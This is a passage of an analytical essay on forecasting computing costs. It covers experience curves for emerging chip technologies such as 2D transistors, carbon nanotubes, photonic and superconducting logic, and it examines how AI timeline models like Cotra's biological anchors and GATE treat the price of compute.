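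A 94% transistor yield, or about one failure in 17, is excellent for a research wafer but far too low for a processor. For half of a batch of 5,900-transistor chips to work, no more than about one transistor in 8,500 can fail. Apple's M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors, so by the same calculation the limit is about one in 265 billion. Makers can switch off faulty sections of a chip, which loosens the real limit, but it is still far stricter than one in 17.

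China has a separate effort at Yuanjiwei, a start-up chaired by Bao Wenzhong, one of the designers of the 5,900-transistor processor. In July 2026 the company opened what it calls the world's first pilot line for 2D chips on 200-millimetre wafers, according to *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026). Its first design kit, the set of rules customers follow to design chips for the line, is for a 500-nanometre process. The company wants to match 90-nanometre silicon by the end of 2026 and 5-nanometre silicon by 2029, according to *China's Yuanjiwei Eyes 5nm-Equivalent Chips Without EUV by 2029* (TrendForce, 2026). Silicon makers took about 16 years to get from 90 to 5 nanometres.

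Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, would also replace the channel. They conduct very well, but a batch usually contains some that behave like metal and cannot switch off. The largest nanotube processor is a 16-bit design with more than 14,000 transistors, described by Hills, Lau and colleagues in *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (2019). Later circuits have been smaller. Researchers at Peking University made an AI processor with 3,000 nanotube transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists claim carbon nanotube transistor breakthrough*. In July 2026 another team there reported the first nanotube circuits that save space by stacking one type of transistor on top of the other. These circuits are basic logic gates, a one-bit memory cell and a ring oscillator, which is a loop of inverters for measuring speed, according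 to TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026).

Silicon continues to advance in the meantime. Imec's plan for the industry runs to 0.3-nanometre nodes in 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*).

### Light and superconductors

Photonic processors would use light to multiply and add, and ordinary electronics for everything else. The chip encodes numbers in beams of light, optical components scale the beams, and detectors add them up.

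*Nature* published papers on two such processors in April 2025. One processor, called PACE, has more than 16,000 photonic components on one chip, runs at up to 1 gigahertz and returns an answer in as little as 3 nanoseconds. A separate electronic chip supplies its logic, memory and control, according to *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2025). PACE multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix, so it does 4,096 multiplications per cycle, or about 4 trillion a second. An H100 does roughly 120 times as many using 16-bit numbers, while PACE's inputs are binary, according to *Physics World*.

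The other processor, by Nicholas Harris and colleagues, has four 128 × 128 matrices and runs AI models, including one for processing language, according to Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light*. In heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, an outside expert said that the start-up behind the processor had disclosed too little for a conclusive assessment, and that he thought its accuracy was still inadequate. Analogue light signals pick up errors that digital circuits do not, and the system has to convert the signals to digital form and back.

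Photonic processors have since become faster. *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, 2026) reports more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. That is about the H100's peak rate with 16-bit numbers, though operations in an optical chip are usually less precise.

Optical links, which carry data between chips as light, are much closer to everyday use, and data centres already connect servers with optical fibre. These links replace copper wires, so they would cut the cost of moving data without changing the logic die. Manufacturers have sold the parts for decades, so an experience curve for them is possible.

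Superconducting logic would replace transistors with Josephson junctions, switches made of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them, which work at around 4 degrees above absolute zero. Golden, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of Flux Trapping in and Fabrication of Large-Scale Superconductor Circuits*, tested chips with 108,500 junctions in a 5-millimetre square. These were shift registers, which only pass bits along a chain. A superconducting chip can trap a magnetic field as it cools, which stops parts of the chip from working. Designs with narrow slits to collect the field worked after every cooldown.

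In September 2026 imec reported a circuit with 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, according to Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density*. That is nearly nine times the density of the shift registers, but an H100 has about 10 billion transistors per square centimetre.

Size is the main obstacle for superconducting logic. The best-known type stores bits in loops that need large inductors. A 32-bit multiplier of this type takes up 550 square millimetres and draws about 85 amperes, according to *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026). An H100's logic die is about 50% larger and contains thousands of multipliers.

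| Challenger | Largest demonstrations | Size | Reported yield | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes | 16-bit processor | Over 14,000 transistors | | 2019 |
| Molybdenum disulfide | 32-bit processor | 5,900 transistors | 99.8% of test inverters | 2025 |
| 2D materials | Transistors on 300 mm wafers | Separate transistors | 94% | 2026 |
| Light | PACE matrix multiplier | Over 16,000 photonic components | | 2025 |
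| Superconductors | Shift registers | 108,500 junctions | Best designs worked in every cooldown | 2025 |

### Why an experience curve cannot start

An experience-curve forecast requires a cost at some date, the cumulative production at that date and an exponent. All three are missing for every challenger in the table. The cost of a research chip can't serve as the starting cost, because most of it is the salaries of the people who made the chip, and nobody will manufacture the same chip later.

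Even after the first sale, the starting point for counting production is partly a matter of choice. Suppose a company makes 1,000 wafers for research, sells a first batch of 100 and then makes 1,000 more. If the research wafers count, cumulative production has not quite doubled, and a 20% learning rate implies that cost will fall by 19%. If they don't count, production has gone from 100 to 1,100, which implies a fall of 54%. This problem fades as output grows, so it is worst in the first few years, when investors and governments most want a forecast.

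The error formula of Lafond and colleagues fails at the same point, because part of it is divided by the number of years of data minus one. With one year of data, the error is infinite. With two, the part that depends on the forecast horizon and record length is 30 for a five-year forecast, compared with 5.7 for DRAM.

Yuanjiwei has begun offering to make other companies' designs on its pilot line, so 2D chips may soon have a first price. But that would be the price of prototypes made on a 500-nanometre process, and it would be of little use for estimating the cost of an AI accelerator.

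Forecasters can track transistor counts before anything is on sale, but these don't measure cost. The transistor count of 2D processors rose from 115 in 2017 to 5,900 in 2025, doubling about every 17 months. At that rate, a 2D processor would reach 184 billion transistors around 2060. But two points can't show that growth is steady, and it could stall, as it seems to have for nanotube processors, the largest of which dates from 2019. Progress could also be much faster if TSMC applies the tools and methods it already has for silicon.

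### Cost models, experts and comparisons

An engineering cost model adds up the steps needed to make a product. It needs no production history, and for chips the central sum is short:

cost per working die = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × e^(−D × A))

As with silicon carbide, D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes that a silicon wafer at the 5-nanometre node costs $17,500. Such a wafer holds about 60 dies of 8 square centimetres. Suppose a new channel material adds $3,500 to the cost of processing the wafer. The defect densities below are illustrative.

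| Case | Wafer cost | Defects per cm² | Working dies per wafer | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $17,500 | 0.1 | 27 | $650 |
| New material, same defects | $21,000 | 0.1 | 27 | $780 |
| New material, three times the defects | $21,000 | 0.3 | 5.4 | $3,900 |
| New material, five times the defects | $21,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 | $19,100 |

(The silicon figure is higher than the roughly $450 that each of the B200's dies costs, partly because makers can sell dies with a few faulty sections switched off.) An engineer can estimate the cost of the extra steps fairly well from the machines and materials they use, but those steps raise the cost of a die by only 20%. Five times the defects raise it roughly another 25-fold, and nobody knows what the defect density of a 2D logic die would be in mass production. Cost models are therefore better at showing which unknown matters most than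 at forecasting the price. They can also rule out a material whose extra steps cost more than its best possible performance is worth, since no improvement in yield would make it worthwhile.

The second substitute is to ask experts. People who work on a material know things that no published paper contains, but they are also raising money for it. In January 2026, Shanghai's 2D line was due to begin full-scale production by June, according to China Daily's *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (2026). Instead, a pilot line opened in July with version 0.1 of a design kit. The American start-up Snowcap says it has solved the main problems that kept superconducting chips off the market, and it planned to produce test chips at the end of 2026, according to eeNews Europe. Outsiders have less reason to be optimistic, but they often lack the information to judge, as with the photonic processor.

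Experts without a stake in the outcome also make large errors, some optimistic and some pessimistic. The 450-millimetre wafers that Intel expected never arrived, and solar costs fell several times faster than climate modellers projected. Expert surveys may be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a million-transistor chip made from 2D materials will work by 2030. The answers are easier to check, and experts who prove well calibrated on these questions deserve more weight when they forecast cost.

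The third substitute is to borrow a learning rate from a product that already has one. If a challenger starts at ten times silicon's price and silicon's price stays fixed, the challenger would need the following growth in cumulative production to match that price.

| Learning rate borrowed from | Rate | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon carbide substrates | 16% | 13.2 | 9,500-fold |
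| The usual assumption | 20% | 10.3 | 1,300-fold |
| Solar modules | 24% | 8.4 | 340-fold |
| DRAM | 38% | 4.8 | 28-fold |
| Transistors | 44% | 4.0 | 16-fold |

The answers differ by a factor of about 600, and no rule determines which row applies. One reason to use the compound-semiconductor rates is that those materials were also newcomers competing with silicon. However, silicon carbide's costs come largely from slow crystal growth, while a 2D transistor uses a layer of material only a few atoms thick. DRAM and transistors became cheaper mainly by shrinking, and 2D materials are attractive because they might allow further shrinking.

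Every row also describes a material or product that survived. Of the three thin-film materials that challenged silicon solar cells, only cadmium telluride kept a significant market. A forecast based on past materials should therefore start with the chance that the new product never reaches volume production, though three cases are too few to estimate that chance.

### The break-even sum

In the simplest case, a challenger's calculations cost ten times as much as silicon's, its learning rate is 25%, and silicon's price stays constant. These prices are for the whole accelerator, not the logic die alone. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the challenger's cost by 0.75. After eight doublings, when cumulative production is 256 times its starting level, its calculations cost 10 × 0.75^8, or about 1.001, times as much as silicon's.

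Silicon's price has not stood still. Epoch AI's estimate is that price-performance rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, so the price of a calculation fell by about a third each year. The time to catch up is then

years = ln(G) ÷ (w × ln(g) − s)

where G is the starting price ratio, w the challenger's experience exponent (0.415 for a 25% learning rate), g the factor by which its cumulative production grows each year, and s the natural logarithm of silicon's yearly gain, here ln(1.49) or 0.399. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, the challenger never catches up.

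If the challenger doubles its cumulative production every year, its cost falls by 25% a year while silicon's falls by 33%. The ratio of the challenger's cost to silicon's then grows by 12% a year, and after ten years the challenger costs 30 times as much as silicon. To keep the ratio from growing, the challenger's cumulative production has to grow at least 2.6-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in the capacity of all accelerators sold.

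If it quadruples production every year, its cost falls by 44% a year and it gains on silicon by 16% a year. It catches up after 13 years, with 70 million times its starting output. The result depends heavily on silicon's rate of improvement:

| Silicon's yearly gain in price-performance | Challenger doubles production yearly | Challenger quadruples production yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years, 256-fold | 4 years, 256-fold |
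| 20% | 22 years, 3.8 million-fold | 6 years, 3,400-fold |
| 33% | About 920 years | 8 years, 60,000-fold |
| 49% | Never | 13 years, 70 million-fold |

The 33% row uses the rate that Epoch AI found for GPUs from 2006 to 2021, which is also the rate for 2023 to 2025 under less favourable assumptions about chip prices and speeds. A slowdown in silicon would help a challenger more than almost anything the challenger's makers could do. Such slowdowns have happened before, for example in Intel's processors after 2004.

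Until the challenger breaks even with silicon, its customers have to pay extra. Suppose they start by spending $10 million a year. In the 13-year case, production grows fourfold a year and the price falls by 44%, so spending grows 2.25-fold a year. It reaches about $390 billion a year at break-even, twice what buyers spent in 2025 on the 24 chips that Epoch AI tracks. Over the 13 years, customers would pay about $86 billion more than the same calculations would have cost on silicon. If silicon's price stayed constant and the challenger's production doubled every year, the extra cost would be about $240 million.

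The calculation assumes that a processor built on a new material gets cheaper only as more of that processor is made, that it competes with silicon for the same customers, and that it competes only on price. Each of these assumptions may be wrong.

### Sharing silicon's design gains

Part of silicon's 49% comes from accelerators' shorter number formats, circuits specialised for AI, and better packaging and memory, which have little to do with silicon itself. A nanotube or 2D transistor that fits into an existing chip design could benefit from all of these, and its makers would only have to catch up with the gains from manufacturing.

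If design accounted for half of the 49% (in logarithms), silicon's remaining advantage would grow by 22% a year. A challenger that quadrupled production every year would break even in about six years, at 4,900 times its starting output, while one that doubled production every year would need 26 years. The one-half share is an assumption, because no source separates the two kinds of gain for accelerators.

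Designs don't transfer automatically, though. Before building a chip, engineers simulate it with compact models, which are simple equations for how each transistor behaves. Trakarnvanich and colleagues consider the lack of industrial-grade compact models for 2D transistors a critical bottleneck. The 5,900-transistor processor uses a library of 25 kinds of logic unit, and its designers had to leave out more complex ones because the transistors did not separate a 0 from a 1 clearly enough. The processor also uses only one of the two transistor types that silicon logic combines, which makes existing designs harder to copy.

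Photonic and superconducting chips would benefit much less from the work done on silicon. Shorter number formats help photonic chips, whose precision is limited, but most circuit designs for silicon are no use to them. Superconducting chips need new designs for nearly everything.

### Reusing silicon's factories

Chipmakers can already use silicon equipment for several of the new materials. In 2020 researchers made nanotube transistors on 200-millimetre wafers in a commercial silicon plant and at a foundry, according to MIT. Imec makes its 2D transistors with the same EUV machines used for advanced silicon, and Snowcap plans to build its superconducting chips on 300-millimetre wafers with a standard process. Many 2D materials can also be added at below 400°C, so makers can put them on top of finished silicon circuits. One team built a 2D flash memory on a commercial silicon chip this way,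 with a yield of 94.34%.

Some steps do have to change. Silicon makers set a transistor's switching voltage by firing ions into it. That doesn't work on a sheet three atoms thick, so the team behind the 5,900-transistor processor used different gate metals instead, according to Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025). Imec reversed the usual order of work, making the metal contacts first, laying the 2D sheet over them and adding the gate last.

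Reuse greatly lowers the starting price, and ten times silicon's price may be too pessimistic for a material that needs only a few extra steps. It also limits how far the price can fall, as with gallium nitride on silicon. In the cost model above, a wafer with a new channel carries $17,500 of ordinary processing and $3,500 of new steps. Even if learning made the new steps free, the wafer would still cost as much as a silicon one. Unless the new steps replace expensive old ones, such a chip can beat silicon only by doing more calculations.

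A processor built on a new material may not have to do many more operations than a silicon one to match its cost per operation, because the logic die is a small part of an accelerator's price. If its dies were ten times as expensive, a B200 would break even by being 25% faster at the same dollar margin, or about 2.3 times as fast at the same percentage margin, provided it needed no extra memory.

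Reuse also means that an established chipmaker could introduce the new material. TSMC, for example, is helping to develop 2D transistors. If it adopts them, it will sell them to its existing customers as another node. A forecaster would probably never see a separate price for the material, and its costs and gains would be part of silicon's trend. The long-run trend for accelerators would then be a more reliable guide, since new materials would help to continue it, and a separate forecast for the material would be less necessary.

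### Winning on energy

Superconducting logic has the largest claimed energy advantage. Johnson (2025), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports that a 4-bit adder made from 5-nanometre silicon uses about 100,000 times as much energy as one made from the most energy-efficient kind of superconducting circuit. When the electricity for the superconducting circuit's refrigerator is included, the silicon adder uses about 100 times as much.

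That figure covers an adder, but much of an accelerator's electricity is used for memory and moving data. If arithmetic used 30% of a chip's electricity, cutting that use a hundredfold would reduce the total by just under 30%. Superconducting circuits also move data with very little loss, so a system built entirely from them might save much more, but nobody has built one of useful size.

The best energy and speed figures also come from different circuits. One kind uses about 10^−21 joules per operation, while another reaches clock speeds above 100 gigahertz. In the conventional version of the fast kind, the resistors that supply current waste about 20 times as much power as the switching uses. A newer version removes those resistors, and an arithmetic unit built with it ran at up to 30 gigahertz (Yoshikawa 2025).

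Electricity is too cheap for energy efficiency alone to justify a much more expensive chip. A silicon accelerator that sells for $32,000 and draws 2.1 kilowatts, including its supporting equipment, uses about $5,900 of electricity over four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A competing chip that did the same work for $320,000 and used no electricity would save $5,900 on power but cost $288,000 more to buy. Electricity would have to cost about $3.90 per kilowatt-hour, nearly 50 times as much, for the two to cost the same overall.

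A data centre that can't get more power has a better reason to pay for efficiency, because if chips need a tenth of the power, it can run and rent out ten times as many. But at the April 2026 rent of $3.68 an hour, a chip that does the work of a B200 earns about $129,000 in four years of continuous rental. A $320,000 chip would lose money even if the power, building and network were free. A $96,000 chip, at three times the silicon price, would leave $33,000 to cover the server, network and building, so a large saving in power might just be worth the price while rents stay this high.

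## What do AI timeline models assume about the price of compute?

None of the main timeline models uses an experience curve to set the price of compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, assumed that the price halves every 2.5 years. Later models make the price depend on research spending, or forecast the stock of chips without including a price. Prices have fallen at close to the rate Cotra assumed. Her starting price was probably too high, by up to tenfold, but most of the error in the model's growth rates came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve.

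### The multiplication behind the forecasts

Many timeline models start from the same identity:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Spending on one training run, multiplied by FLOP per dollar, gives physical compute. Algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given result since some base year. A developer that spends $1 billion at 10^18 FLOP per dollar gets 10^27 FLOP. If its methods need a quarter of the compute that 2020 methods needed, the run's effective compute is 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute advanced AI requires, then works out when a training run will reach that amount.

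Because the three factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold. Errors can also cancel, so a forecast of effective compute can be right even when two of its inputs are wrong.

### Cotra's price trend and its ceiling

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. She based the compute requirement on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. Another, the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution, gave about 10^45 FLOP. Her estimates of the requirement spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. She devoted most of her time to these estimates and much less to spending, prices and algorithms.

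She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that a dollar would never buy more than 10^24 FLOP.

The 2.5-year halving time is a compromise between two trends, as shown by the passages that Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes. Prices had fallen relatively slowly from 2008 to 2018, and Cotra thought this recent trend was more informative because chip manufacturing was probably reaching diminishing returns. But the faster trend before it had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware. She saw no good reason to extend the trend of one slow decade over a period several times as long.

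She had two further reasons to expect the price of compute to fall faster. A technical adviser told her that Nvidia's A100 was a large improvement on its predecessor, the V100, which suggested that performance per dollar was doubling every 2 to 2.5 years rather than every 3.5. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain over five to ten years as chips became more specialised for AI. Moving data accounted for 70 to 80% of a GPU's cost, and keeping memory closer to the circuits could cut total costs by a factor of three. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give another factor of two.

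A sixfold gain from specialisation equals 20% a year if spread over ten years, or 43% a year over five. Halving the price of compute every 2.5 years requires gains of 32% a year. Specialisation could therefore supply at least two-thirds of the assumed progress for a while, but another source of gains would then have to replace it.

Cotra's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar depends on progress beyond the foreseeable improvements to silicon chips, which she listed and concluded would eventually level off. She thought unforeseen improvements and other kinds of hardware could raise FLOP per dollar several orders of magnitude above silicon's plateau. She considered optical computing the nearest prospect. Three-dimensional circuits, quantum computing and reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information, seemed more distant.

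The ceiling is 2.5 million times the 2025 starting value, and prices that halved every 2.5 years would reach it in about 2078. Since none of this hardware has a cost record, the ceiling is a judgment rather than an extrapolation. Cotra trusted her price forecast only until about 2040. She had read none of the chip industry's cost forecasts and interviewed no hardware experts. She thought her price estimates were the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

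### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra raised the starting value to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, 9.5 times the original figure. She gave three reasons:

- The V100 was already on its way out in 2020, and the A100 delivered two to three times as much performance per dollar.
- She had used the public rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour, but large companies paid two to three times less.
- Developers had raised utilisation from about a third of peak speed to about a half.

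Multiplying the low ends of these corrections gives a factor of 6, and multiplying the high ends gives 13.5. The corrections cover the choice of chip, the price a large buyer pays and how efficiently it uses the chip, but not how fast prices fall. Still, at a 2.5-year halving time, a 9.5-fold correction equals about eight years of progress. The update also moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

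### What the superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model that Hadshar could put the answers into it. About 30 superforecasters answered each of these.

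One question was about the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median answer for 2024 converts to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price halves every 4.1 years, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. At that rate, compute would become about 70 times cheaper between 2025 and 2050, compared with about 1,000 times cheaper under Cotra's trend.

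Part of the gap comes from the question, which was about a chip's retail price at launch, so the superforecasters had no reason to include discounts for large buyers or the gains from specialising chips for AI. Over the longer run, they were more doubtful than Cotra about new kinds of hardware, and they also mentioned physical limits, a possible war over Taiwan and the difficulty of continuing Moore's law.

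Some of the gap was due to error. Five of the eight forecasters on one team relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, and some predicted future prices higher than those already available. The 4.1-year figure is therefore weak evidence about the long-run trend, even though it came from forecasters with good track records.

Cotra and the superforecasters differed even more on spending. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this sum would double every 2.5 years. She reasoned backwards from 2040, when she thought a company might spend $100 billion on a run. She also capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Many superforecasters instead applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Their median was $35 million for 2024, doubling every 8.4 years. Hadshar found that this difference in spending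 growth separated the two sets of results more than any other input did.

The superforecasters did not accept Cotra's model, however. With their inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median estimate was 3.75%.

### Price as a result of research

In Cotra's model, the price of compute falls at a rate that doesn't depend on anything else in the model. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has a similar structure, multiplying investment by price-performance and adjusting for algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise examines what happens if current trends in compute, investment and hardware continue to 2030.

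Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model makes the rate of progress depend on research. It divides hardware and software research into many tasks, and AI can take over a growing share of them. Better AI speeds up research, which makes compute cheaper and algorithms more efficient, and these improvements lead to better AI.

Epoch AI used the same idea in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the whole economy. If H is hardware efficiency, in FLOP per year per dollar, and R is yearly spending on hardware research, then

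growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ

Here θ sets how productive research is, and λ sets how strongly extra spending speeds it up. If φ is positive, each improvement is harder to find than the one before. If φ equals λ, research spending has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same rate.

The last factor, Λ, slows progress as efficiency approaches a physical limit. It is the fraction of the logarithmic distance from the starting efficiency to the limit that remains. If efficiency started at 10^18 and the limit were 10^22, progress would be at half speed by 10^20. GATE's limit slows progress from the beginning, whereas Cotra's ceiling matters only when the price reaches it.

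*GATE* also makes compute more expensive when buyers want it quickly. In its cost formula, the ratio of what buyers actually pay to what the same chips would cost with no bottlenecks is

((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

where x is the capacity bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, and a and χ set the severity of the bottlenecks. With a at 1 and χ at 3, both illustrative, adding half as much capacity as already exists costs 1.6 times the normal price. Doubling the stock costs 2.3 times the normal price. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2 realistic, partly because a chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production.

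In GATE, a surge in purchases raises the price of compute, the opposite of what an experience curve predicts. Both effects can occur, over different time spans. The memory shortage of 2026 fits GATE's formula better than any experience curve, while the long decline in DRAM prices fits a learning rate better than it fits bottlenecks. In GATE, the long-run decline comes entirely from research, so producing more chips does not in itself make them cheaper. That partly fits the evidence from solar, although revenue from larger markets funded much of the solar research.

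*GATE* starts from the H100's 2023 price, at which each dollar of hardware provides about 10^18 FLOP per year. In the model, hardware improvements apply only to new chips, while better algorithms also make existing chips more useful. The stock of chips loses about 30% of its value a year through wear and obsolescence, so benefiting from falling prices requires constant purchases.

### Chips without a price

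Other models forecast the number of chips directly, without using dollar figures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents, will grow 2.25-fold a year and reach about ten times its starting level by December 2027. The leading company would by then use about 10 gigawatts of power. The chip estimate is based on supply limits, such as how many chips factories can make and package.

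The group's newer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also takes compute as a series of yearly amounts. It combines these with estimates of human labour and AI assistance to work out how fast software improves. It then predicts coding ability by extending measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

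This model does not represent price separately. If chip prices fell more slowly than expected, companies could buy fewer chips for the same money, and the forecaster would have to lower the compute series by hand. The model also leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accounts for it by adjusting his own estimate of progress after full coding automation.

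Compute growth still affects the forecast dates. The December 2025 version's median date for fully automated coding is about five years later than in the group's earlier model, and slower growth in compute and human labour accounts for about one of those years. The projected growth slows over time. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected training compute growth to slow.

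*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role. Its forecast is based on a series for OpenAI's compute, and if that compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. An error in predicted prices could change the forecast a good deal, but only through the quantity of compute.

None of the AI Futures Project's revisions to its timelines in 2026 resulted from new information about compute prices. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines mainly because time horizons were growing faster and coding agents were improving. Over the summer, the forecasters added two other ways to predict automated coding, based on AI's speed-up of programmers and on company revenue. The compute inputs dated from the previous December. The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), followed METR's estimate that Anthropic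 was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. All of the forecasters now think that an AI as good as the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

| Model | How compute enters | What determines its price |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020, 2022) | Spending × FLOP per dollar | Time trend with a ceiling |
| Tournament answers (2022) | The same, in Cotra's model | Time trend from two forecasts |
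| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Spending × price-performance | Separate hardware trend |
| Davidson (2023) | Spending and research | Hardware research, which AI speeds up |
| *GATE* (2025) | Spending and research | Hardware research, physical limits and bottlenecks |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Stock of chips | No price |
| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | Series of yearly amounts | No price |

### What an experience curve would change

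In the identity, a forecaster can choose spending and FLOP per dollar independently. An experience curve links them, because spending adds to cumulative production. Let s be the yearly growth of spending on accelerators and p the yearly growth of FLOP per dollar, both in natural logarithms. Capacity then grows at s + p, and with a steady experience exponent w,

p = w × (s + p), so p = s × w/(1 − w)

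With the illustrative exponent of 0.44 for AI accelerators, which probably overstates the effect of experience, accelerator spending must grow by about 42% a year for the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, and by about 24% a year for it to halve every 4.1 years. If total spending grew only as fast as the cost of the largest training run, Cotra's assumed growth of 32% a year would give a halving time of 3.2 years, and the superforecasters' 8.6% a year would give 10.7 years.

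Cotra's two assumptions are therefore fairly consistent with each other, but the superforecasters' are consistent only if total spending on accelerators grows much faster than spending on the largest training run. That can happen if companies use most of their chips to serve customers. A fixed price trend leaves out the effect of investment on price, so the price keeps falling at the same rate even in scenarios where investment collapses.

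### How the inputs compare with events

FLOP per dollar depends on whether a developer rents or buys. An H100 rented on a one-year contract at the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour delivered about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at half utilisation. A GB200 bought in 2025 and used for four years delivers about 4.3 × 10^18, but this excludes the cost of the server, the building and the electricity.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Outcome |
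|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 4 × 10^17 (2020); 3.8 × 10^18 (2022) | 7 × 10^17, for 2024 | 1.1 × 10^18 rented; 4.3 × 10^18 bought |
| Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar | 32% | 18% | 33% (2006–2021); 49% (2023–2025) |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | At least $40 million to $95 million in early 2025 |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 22–41% | 54% | About 200% |

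Cotra's 2020 starting value was too low by a factor of about 3 for a renter and 11 for a buyer. Her 2022 value was almost exactly right for a buyer but more than three times too high for a renter. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra's 2020 forecast for both renters and buyers, but still too pessimistic. Hadshar found that Epoch AI's 2023 estimate was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range and closer to Cotra's 2022 figure.

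The spending forecast is harder to check because developers rarely publish the cost of a run. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. At 2025 prices for H100s, 10^26 FLOP cost about $95 million to rent, or $41 million in chip purchases spread over four years of use, so the superforecasters' $35 million was too low. Cotra's original price and spending figures imply a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a plausible size for a large run that year. At actual prices, a run that size would have cost only about $165 million to $380 million, so her pessimism about price offset part of her optimism about spending.

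Cotra and Davidson got the growth of spending and of FLOP per dollar about right, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the rate was about 200%. This caused most of the error in their forecasts of effective compute. They expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, while John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model using Epoch AI's data and projections, put the figure at 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on Crox's review.

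The two growth rates differ by a factor of 3.0 a year. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3, or about three-quarters of the gap on a log scale. The rest comes from spending, price and the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out. Even against the 49% gain of 2023 to 2025, Cotra's 32% price trend was too slow by a factor of only 1.13 a year. Over five years, that error compounds to a factor of 1.8, compared with about 65 for algorithms.

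This comparison covers only growth rates, so it leaves out the error in the starting price, which was a factor of 3 to 11. That is larger than the error in the price trend over five years, but much smaller than the error in algorithms. Getting the starting price right therefore mattered more for Cotra's forecast than getting the rate of decline right.

Cotra based her algorithm estimate mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the algorithmic error, and the data for the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such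 as matching AlexNet. The estimate of 200% a year is itself uncertain, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts the rate at about 250%.

With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of the early 2040s. Cotra's ceiling and her allowance for optical or quantum hardware hardly matter to a date that close. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

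Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a related criticism. He thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a wide distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need, but single values for the halving time of prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical forecast.

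## When does a wrong compute price spoil a timeline forecast?

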